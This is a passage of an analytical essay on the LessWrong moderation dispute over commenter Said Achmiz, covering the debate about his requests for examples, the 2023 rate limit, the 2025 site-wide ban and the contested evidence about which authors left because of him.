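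Even the narrower claim misses Sabien's stated objection, which was to someone who spends more than 85% of his comments asking others to do work and never does any in return. Sabien called "Do you have examples?" one of the "core, common, prosocial moves", and said that two people need not balance their contributions every three seconds, or even in every conversation. Habryka was willing to bet that Sabien would not mind a bare request for examples from Habryka or his team. On this account, the same one-word comment can be fine from one person and tiresome from another, depending on what the author expects to follow.

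Several people who were critical of Achmiz defended the question itself. Arnold thought it was "basically just good" and was frustrated that it had become the standard example of Achmiz's rudeness. He wrote that an author who is asked it can give an example, admit that the idea is speculative, or say nothing and feel a little chagrined. Gwern said that he would ask for three examples where Achmiz asked for one, and that anyone who complained should be ashamed if they could neither give any nor admit they had none.

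### The effort ratio

If the question is good, the remaining complaint is about how much work it causes. Habryka estimated that answering takes five times as much work as asking, which he did not mind where people trust each other. But he argued in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that among opponents this ratio allowed something like a DDoS attack, in which an attacker sends a server so many requests that it stops working. A critic could wear down almost any author by asking enough questions, however good the author's writing was.

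Suppose a question takes 2 minutes to write and 10 minutes to answer. A critic who asks six questions spends 12 minutes, and the author needs an hour to answer them. If the critic twice rejects every answer and asks again, both totals triple, to 36 minutes for the critic and three hours for the author, while the ratio stays at five to one.

The ratio also leaves out everyone else who reads the answer. If 40 readers would each have puzzled over the same point for a minute, one question and its answer take 12 minutes and save 40. If only the critic was puzzled, the exchange is probably a waste of the author's time. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to judge whether a question is useful.

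Davis argues along similar lines in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. He writes that critics nearly always have the easier job because checking something usually takes less work than producing it. He adds that an honest author gains when a question exposes a real flaw, and that readers can downvote questions that aren't worth answering. He thinks the comparison to an attack works only if every unanswered question takes points from the author and gives them to the critic. He doubts that readers keep score this way, since thorough answers often earn high karma and probing questions rarely do.

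He is right that the ratio is not wrong in itself. A reader who spots an error in a proof in five minutes has helped the author even if fixing it takes a week. "Examples?" is different because the critic has noticed only that something is missing, and nobody can check the examples until the author produces them. Downvoting is also a weak remedy if Habryka was right that few people vote deep in a thread. He thought that those who did were mostly moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments, and that readers rarely downvote an opening question. He said that he does not look at voting data and was not confident of this.

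Habryka's comparison with mathematics seminars depended on the unwelcome questions being easy to answer, and in 2025 Achmiz suggested a way to test this. He proposed finding every comment he had written that was some version of "Examples?" and counting how many the author or anyone else had easily answered. He asked readers to predict first whether the figure would be 100%, 50% or 10%, and argued that the comparison failed if it was low.

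Habryka replied to several of Achmiz's other points but offered no count. The closest thing to a count is the check of five threads in 2020, which covered requests for definitions. Both sides later argued from selected cases. When a defender cited threads in which an explanation had satisfied Achmiz, a critic replied, "Good to know it's ever happened!", and said such cases were extremely uncommon in their experience.

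A full count of how often the question was answered would be useful, but either side could claim almost any result as support. A high count would mean that the question was usually easy to answer, as Achmiz's scenarios suggest, but also that he was often asking for things people could easily supply, as Habryka's comparison suggests. A low count could mean that many posts had no examples to support them, or that many authors did not want to talk to him. To tell these explanations apart, someone would also have to record what happened after the first answer and whether other readers found it useful.

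### Arnold's verdict

Arnold first suspended both men until they reached an agreement with the moderators, though he allowed each two comments on the verdict. They could credibly commit to behaving differently, accept a technical limit, or stop commenting on other people's posts. He described them as two of the most complained-about users since the site's relaunch. He wrote that both obeyed the rules but were trying to be good citizens of the kind of site that the moderators did not want LessWrong to be.

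Arnold valued Achmiz's work on the community's websites, admired his resistance to fashionable ideas, and said that most of his comments were "just pretty reasonable and good". He thought the first comment or two that Achmiz left on a post were usually worthwhile, and that the harm came from long arguments on certain topics. To Arnold, Achmiz seemed to want the people he annoyed to leave, even if that meant far fewer posts. Arnold thought this misjudged both how intellectual progress works and how much the comments were worth.

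Arnold then spent a week checking whether he had merely formed a stereotype. He ended up unsure that Achmiz had shown the pattern strongly in recent years, apart from the quarrel with Sabien, and thought it had been more common about five years earlier. The circling thread was the only clear case he could recall offhand. He relied heavily on Achmiz's 2020 claim that authors must answer simple questions, because he thought Achmiz was still putting that pressure on people, whether he meant to or not. This was thin evidence for a penalty in 2023, and Arnold was open about its limits. He was also tired of the subject, and estimated that the moderators had spent at least 100 hours on it, probably closer to 200.

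Arnold gave Achmiz a rate limit of three comments per post per week. That allowed a question, the author's answer and a response, but ended the exchange before it could escalate. He also wanted the limit to show that the problem arose deep in the threads rather than with the first request for an example. By the figures used above, three questions would take up at most 30 minutes of an author's time per week on any one post. The limit fitted Arnold's diagnosis well, but it would also cut off good conversations. One user objected that their own best discussions with friends ran to about 30 turns.

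Achmiz suggested that, if the moderators were worried that authors felt obliged to answer him, they could take the simpler step of telling all users that nobody had to answer anyone. Habryka thought that putting a notice on every comment form because of one user would make the point seem more important than it was. Arnold liked a narrower version, in which the site would suggest moving on once someone had downvoted and answered the same person twice in a thread, and Achmiz thought this was a good direction. Habryka had also suggested paying Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less, noting that the decision had already taken about two and a half weeks of staff time.

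Another moderator, Ruby, warned Sabien for his part in the conflict, and Sabien said he felt fairly treated by both the warning and his week's suspension. Achmiz's rate limit lasted three months. When it ran out, Arnold said he did not plan to bring it back unless a new problem came up.

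## The 2025 ban and the evidence on authors who left

In mid-2025 an author on LessWrong banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. The author was probably Gordon Seidoh Worley, who later wrote that he had thought about when he might "unban him". Achmiz objected on his shortform, a user's own page for brief posts, where he and others called the author a coward. Wei Dai, a longtime user, then argued that authors should not have this power at all, and the resulting thread ran to about 61,000 words.

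In August Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years. He wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to teach Achmiz to be a good commenter by Habryka's standards. Achmiz replied that the two of them simply disagreed, and that he could just as well claim to have spent seven years teaching Habryka to run a forum. Habryka said he would not object to that sentence.

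Habryka considered recruiting a panel of independent judges but decided against it because good judges would be expensive and, in his experience, committee members rarely care enough about the outcome. He gave Achmiz two weeks to answer questions in a single comment thread. He left the software's ban setting off because he trusted Achmiz to obey without it.

### Contempt and mutual praise

Habryka based much of his argument on two ways a forum can go bad. In one, which he called the sneer attractor, people disparage things without saying what is wrong with them. Each reader fills in their own complaint, so people seem to agree even when they don't share a view. If this happened to LessWrong, he expected it to die quietly as fewer people risked posting new ideas.

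In the LinkedIn attractor, nobody says anything bad about anyone. Two people both gain by praising each other, and such bargains spread until the whole group protects its members' reputations. This hurts people who are trying to find out whom to trust and have no say in the bargain. Habryka's example was a hospital's doctors banding together to refuse a trial that would measure which of them were most effective.

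Habryka thought Achmiz protected LessWrong from mutual praise. To many users, Achmiz stood for the principle that "you do not own your reputation", so authors may not stop others from openly judging their work. Habryka said he cared about this too. But he also thought Achmiz pushed the site toward contempt, with comments that made readers feel superior to people who say wrong things without helping those readers say fewer wrong things themselves.

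Davis answered that the description does not fit, because Achmiz states his objection and explains it at length when asked. Davis is mostly right. Achmiz's "Hm." on the yeast post came close to a sneer, but he explained it as soon as Hoffman asked. Habryka's charge of strategic ambiguity fits the description better, since he thought Achmiz implied a judgment of authors through his questions while taking care not to state it.

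Davis also thought the moderators had left critics no acceptable way to express a low opinion. Habryka had said he could handle disdain if Achmiz expressed it openly. But when Davis wrote that the moderators were pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language would get him banned in other threads. The two positions are compatible, since a critic can state a harsh judgment plainly without scorn. But Habryka had declined to say which kinds of open aggression he would accept, so blunt critics had to guess what was allowed.

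### Which authors stayed away

In a footnote to the announcement, Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason for not wanting to post or comment. The user Sting asked for their names in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?* (2025). Sting thought the claim would justify a ban if true, but that the comments Habryka had quoted did not. Habryka removed the question from the site's listings and moved it into the comments under his announcement, saying he did not want a series of separate posts reopening the case. Davis later looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable one.

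In June, Achmiz had asked who would be put off by a commenter who was not abusive. Habryka guessed more than half of the authors who had written over ten posts that Achmiz had commented on. He listed Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand, himself and "dozens of others".

Davis contacted Alexander, who said he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz. He had heard that Achmiz was very confrontational but could not remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that Achmiz's name had come up when he and Alexander discussed the site's comment sections in about 2019, and that Alexander had probably forgotten. Asked again in May 2026, Alexander said he did not remember and basically trusted Habryka. The two may well have discussed Achmiz, but an author whom Achmiz had discouraged from posting would probably remember something about it.

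In an October 2018 comment, Falkovich told Achmiz that he had thought of him as disagreeable and held it against him, but that his feeling had "flipped entirely to become positive" when he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka summarized this as a frustration that had become a lot better, and recalled that he and Falkovich had talked about the subject, perhaps before that comment. Even if Falkovich did complain earlier, that would not support naming him in 2025 as someone Achmiz discouraged.

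Davis could not reach Yudkowsky and knew of only one direct exchange between him and Achmiz on the site, about whether a work of fiction followed the rules of the game Pathfinder. Van Nostrand had said that "it would be good if Said left LessWrong". Achmiz refused to count her because she was, or had been, a moderator. Her role is a reason for some caution, but moderators also write posts and can find a commenter unpleasant. Of the four people Habryka named besides himself, one wanted Achmiz gone, two did not support the claim, and Yudkowsky has not commented.

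Sabien is the clearest case of an author who withheld work. He told Achmiz that one of his essays was "not on LessWrong because of you, specifically", since he then had no way to keep Achmiz out of the discussion. But Habryka said the quarrel with Sabien had played no substantial part in the ban, and he would probably have acted somewhat sooner without it. Sting therefore left Sabien out of the count.

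Other authors disliked the comments but did not say they had left over them. Trinley Goldenberg described "a strong sense of sneer" and thanked the moderators for the ban. In 2023, DirectedEvolution had named Achmiz as one of three people who made the site worse for them, but opposed site-wide bans for causing discomfort. Lukas Gloor that year called Achmiz's way of asking questions one of the most off-putting things about LessWrong and thought author-level bans were a good solution. A year later, Gloor added that he had since liked a couple of Achmiz's comments and could not remember any that had bothered him.

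Some authors had more mixed views of Achmiz. The user philh found him "frequently incredibly annoying" but occasionally valuable, and had barred him from commenting on philh's personal posts but not on those that reached the front page. Worley had recently had some "genuinely positive" exchanges with him.

The best evidence that authors posted less comes from Arnold. In 2023 he could recall, offhand, seven complaints from users outside the moderation team with more than 2,000 karma. One said they had left the site because of Achmiz. Three or four others said they took part less, or could not have certain important conversations, because of a pattern, with Achmiz as a central example. Arnold gave no names, so nobody can check this as Davis checked Habryka's list. If Arnold was right, the site did lose some writing because of Achmiz, but only one of the seven left over him, and other users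 contributed to the pattern that made people take part less.

Eight users had barred Achmiz from their posts, which Habryka said was by a wide margin the most for any user. This is good evidence that authors disliked his comments, but weaker evidence that they were leaving, because people who have given up on a site have little reason to change who can comment on their posts.

Anyone who did leave may also have had several reasons. One former lurker wrote under the announcement that fear of Achmiz had been "maybe 1/8" of the decision to drift away, and that the effort of learning the site's concepts had mattered more. Habryka thought Hoffman had left more or less because of the yeast argument and a separate quarrel with Sabien, both in 2018. Davis pointed out that Hoffman published more than 20 posts over the next two years.

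sunwillrise, in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, listed several well-known writers who had slowed down or stopped posting. The user suspected that Achmiz had helped, in the aggregate, to push away something the site now lacked, even if each of his comments was worthwhile. That could be true, and no search for individual complaints would settle it. But one of the writers on the list was Gwern, who had defended requests for examples in 2023.

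Sting recognized that authors who had left for good were unlikely to answer Sting's question, so the short list of confirmed cases is probably incomplete. Among the authors who remained, Wei Dai said he would miss Achmiz, and Alicorn, a user for sixteen years, was "disappointed and dismayed" by the ban.

### White ravens

In his reply to the announcement, Achmiz wrote that no example of a top author naming him as a top reason for staying away had turned out to be "straightforwardly true". Habryka then spent about 20 minutes finding the remark Sabien had made to Achmiz about the withheld essay. Asked how he could have missed it, Achmiz said he did not remember every old comment.

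Alice says that white ravens exist. Bob asks to see one, and she points to a plainly black bird. Bob still has no example of a white raven, and he now has a reason to doubt that Alice can tell what color a raven is. If she says she has seen many others, he should trust that less than he would have before. Alice should also become less confident, to the extent that her belief depends on her own sightings.

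This is a fair argument against relying on Habryka's "dozens of others". When Davis checked the few names Habryka gave, two did not support his claim, and Habryka may have misremembered or overstated other private conversations too. The argument weakens Arnold's recollection less, because Arnold was reporting complaints he remembered himself. It also doesn't excuse Achmiz's count of zero, because Habryka had linked to the discussion with Sabien, and Achmiz had taken part in it.

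They also disagreed about who was a top author. Habryka counted Gloor, who had about 4,000 karma and five posts, but not Worley, who had about 10,000 karma. When Achmiz pressed him, he said he meant roughly the 50 or 100 active authors who, in his judgment, contributed most to the site. That is a reasonable definition for a moderator, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether "many" top authors complained.

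Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments and their effects himself. Davis objected that a theory has to make predictions. If Achmiz's comments threatened the site, authors should have been complaining about them, so weak or mistaken complaints would count against the theory.

Davis is right about this. Habryka could judge from his own reading whether a thread was unpleasant or a waste of time, and he was entitled to ban someone for that. But he also wrote that Achmiz's commenting had a real chance of "basically just killing the site". Whether it did depends on how other people responded, and their testimony is some of the most direct evidence of that.

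### Whether author-level bans were enough

An author needs 50 karma to block a user from commenting on their personal posts and 2,000 to block them from commenting on their front-page posts. Davis thought this solved the problem, since authors who disliked Achmiz could block him from theirs while everyone else kept talking to him.

Habryka said the moderators had tried encouraging authors to moderate their own posts, but Achmiz had responded by claiming that anyone who did so was acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment. They told him to stop. According to Habryka, he behaved better for a few months after the 2023 rate limit and then started again. A site-wide ban would also take away Achmiz's votes, which an author-level ban does not.

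Achmiz denied calling for anyone to be punished and said he had only argued for his views. Davis went through the disputed comments and found them reasonable. In one, Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of. In another, he posted a comment he had finished before learning he was barred. He had also answered people who were discussing him, and he stopped examining another user's record of bans when a moderator told him to.

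Davis's list does not mention the charge of cowardice. Calling an author a coward for barring a critic penalizes the author for using the feature, and may make others hesitate to use it. Davis accepts this. He thinks everyone should be free to bar a commenter, and everyone else free to criticize the decision elsewhere, as on most websites. The moderators wanted authors to be able to use the feature without a public argument, and a ban that covers only the author's own posts cannot prevent one.

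In 2026 Anna Salamon, whose essay had helped inspire the rebuilt site, suggested that some authors may realize they want to bar Achmiz only after a long exchange they regret. She proposed barring him from everyone's posts by default and letting individual authors readmit him. This would have protected newcomers while letting Davis keep Achmiz as a critic, though Achmiz could still have written about other people's posts on his shortform.

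Achmiz himself suggested an ignore function, which would hide a person's comments from users who don't want to see them. That would help an author who finds the comments annoying, but not one who worries about what other readers will conclude from an unanswered question. He also proposed separate areas with different standards of rigor, like the old site's Main and Discussion sections, so that people could choose how much scrutiny to expect.

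His other proposal was explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Arnold's 2023 notes, which Habryka reprinted in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, give this some support. Arnold recalled that Achmiz had refused to change his style in general but offered to stop commenting in particular ways if the moderators gave him specific rules. They did, and it "sorta worked for awhile".

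Habryka replied that his announcement did contain rules, such as that commenters are partly responsible for a hidden meaning that many readers find in their words, and that they should not try to win arguments by outlasting people. But he also said that moderators must be able to police the "vibe" of a comment without fully explaining how the words produce it. It is much harder to see how Achmiz could have checked a comment against that standard before posting it than how he could obey a rate limit, which only required counting his comments.

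Habryka thought people who disliked his decisions could reasonably go elsewhere. Davis objected that the site had been rebuilt to provide one shared place for discussion, which makes exclusion from it more serious than exclusion from an ordinary forum. Salamon's own experience of Achmiz had been "clearly and substantially net-positive", and she used to imagine his objections while drafting. She still supported the moderators' authority to ban him, because they had limited time and had tried hard to find another solution.

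### Whether authors should be resilient

In May 2026 Davis published *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, an essay of about 18,000 words. It opens by describing how Achmiz's objections had made one of Davis's earlier posts clearer. His objections made this essay clearer too. Davis had wanted to include a passage that cast Achmiz as the martyr, adapted from an 1890 speech in defense of a jailed publisher. Achmiz called it "too overwrought" and later said it muddled the conclusion. Davis moved it to a footnote and admitted that Achmiz was right.

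Davis holds that if he can't explain something to Achmiz, he probably doesn't understand it. That test is useful only if a good explanation can satisfy Achmiz. In late 2025 a critic advised people not to try explaining things to him unless they would also enjoy explaining things to a chatbot instructed never to agree or understand. A defender answered with two successes, a 2023 exchange about when it is better to limit the damage from errors than to try to avoid them, and a private discussion of an unpublished draft. These show that Achmiz can be satisfied, but not how often strangers satisfy him.

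Much of the 2026 argument was about how much criticism authors should be able to take. Vaniver, by then on the board of the company that runs LessWrong, had borrowed Sabien's phrase "emotional tallness" for a person's capacity to take harsh comments without distress. He had once considered his own capacity a virtue but had come to see it as an incidental fact about himself. Davis replied that strength was a better comparison than height, because people can train it. He quoted Vaniver's 2013 remark that responding well to criticism "is a skill that takes development". He added that a forum devoted to reasoning would not ban its most intelligent members to make the others comfortable.

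Vaniver answered on May 30, agreeing that fortitude is a virtue but saying that it is also a virtue to be "smooth instead of rough". People were complaining about how much fortitude Achmiz required from everyone else, not about his own. Vaniver said that in 2013 he had generalized from his own experience when he should have asked other people about theirs. He also pointed to the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in seventeenth-century London. He thought its members took courtesy seriously because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. Another commenter added that the society's manners let a gentleman report a different experimental result without calling anyone a liar.

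Davis thought a forum could require resilience and let people work out how to acquire it. In 2008 Michael Vassar, a senior figure in the community, harshly rebuked Davis for a bad comment and threatened to ban him. The rebuke hurt, but Davis learned from it, and he stayed because he badly wanted to be near Yudkowsky's writing. Vaniver granted that such a rule has some value, but said the important question was which environment produces more people who welcome criticism.

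Davis's story shows that a harsh rebuke can teach someone who is determined to stay. People who left after similar treatment would not be there to tell their stories. Vaniver's example is also weak evidence, since he said he was relying mainly on one historian. When Vaniver asked Davis why the original LessWrong had declined, Davis said he had no explanation, except that there were probably several causes.

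The argument over the ban continued into July 2026. Davis did not expect the moderators to reverse it, and it is due to run until August 2028.
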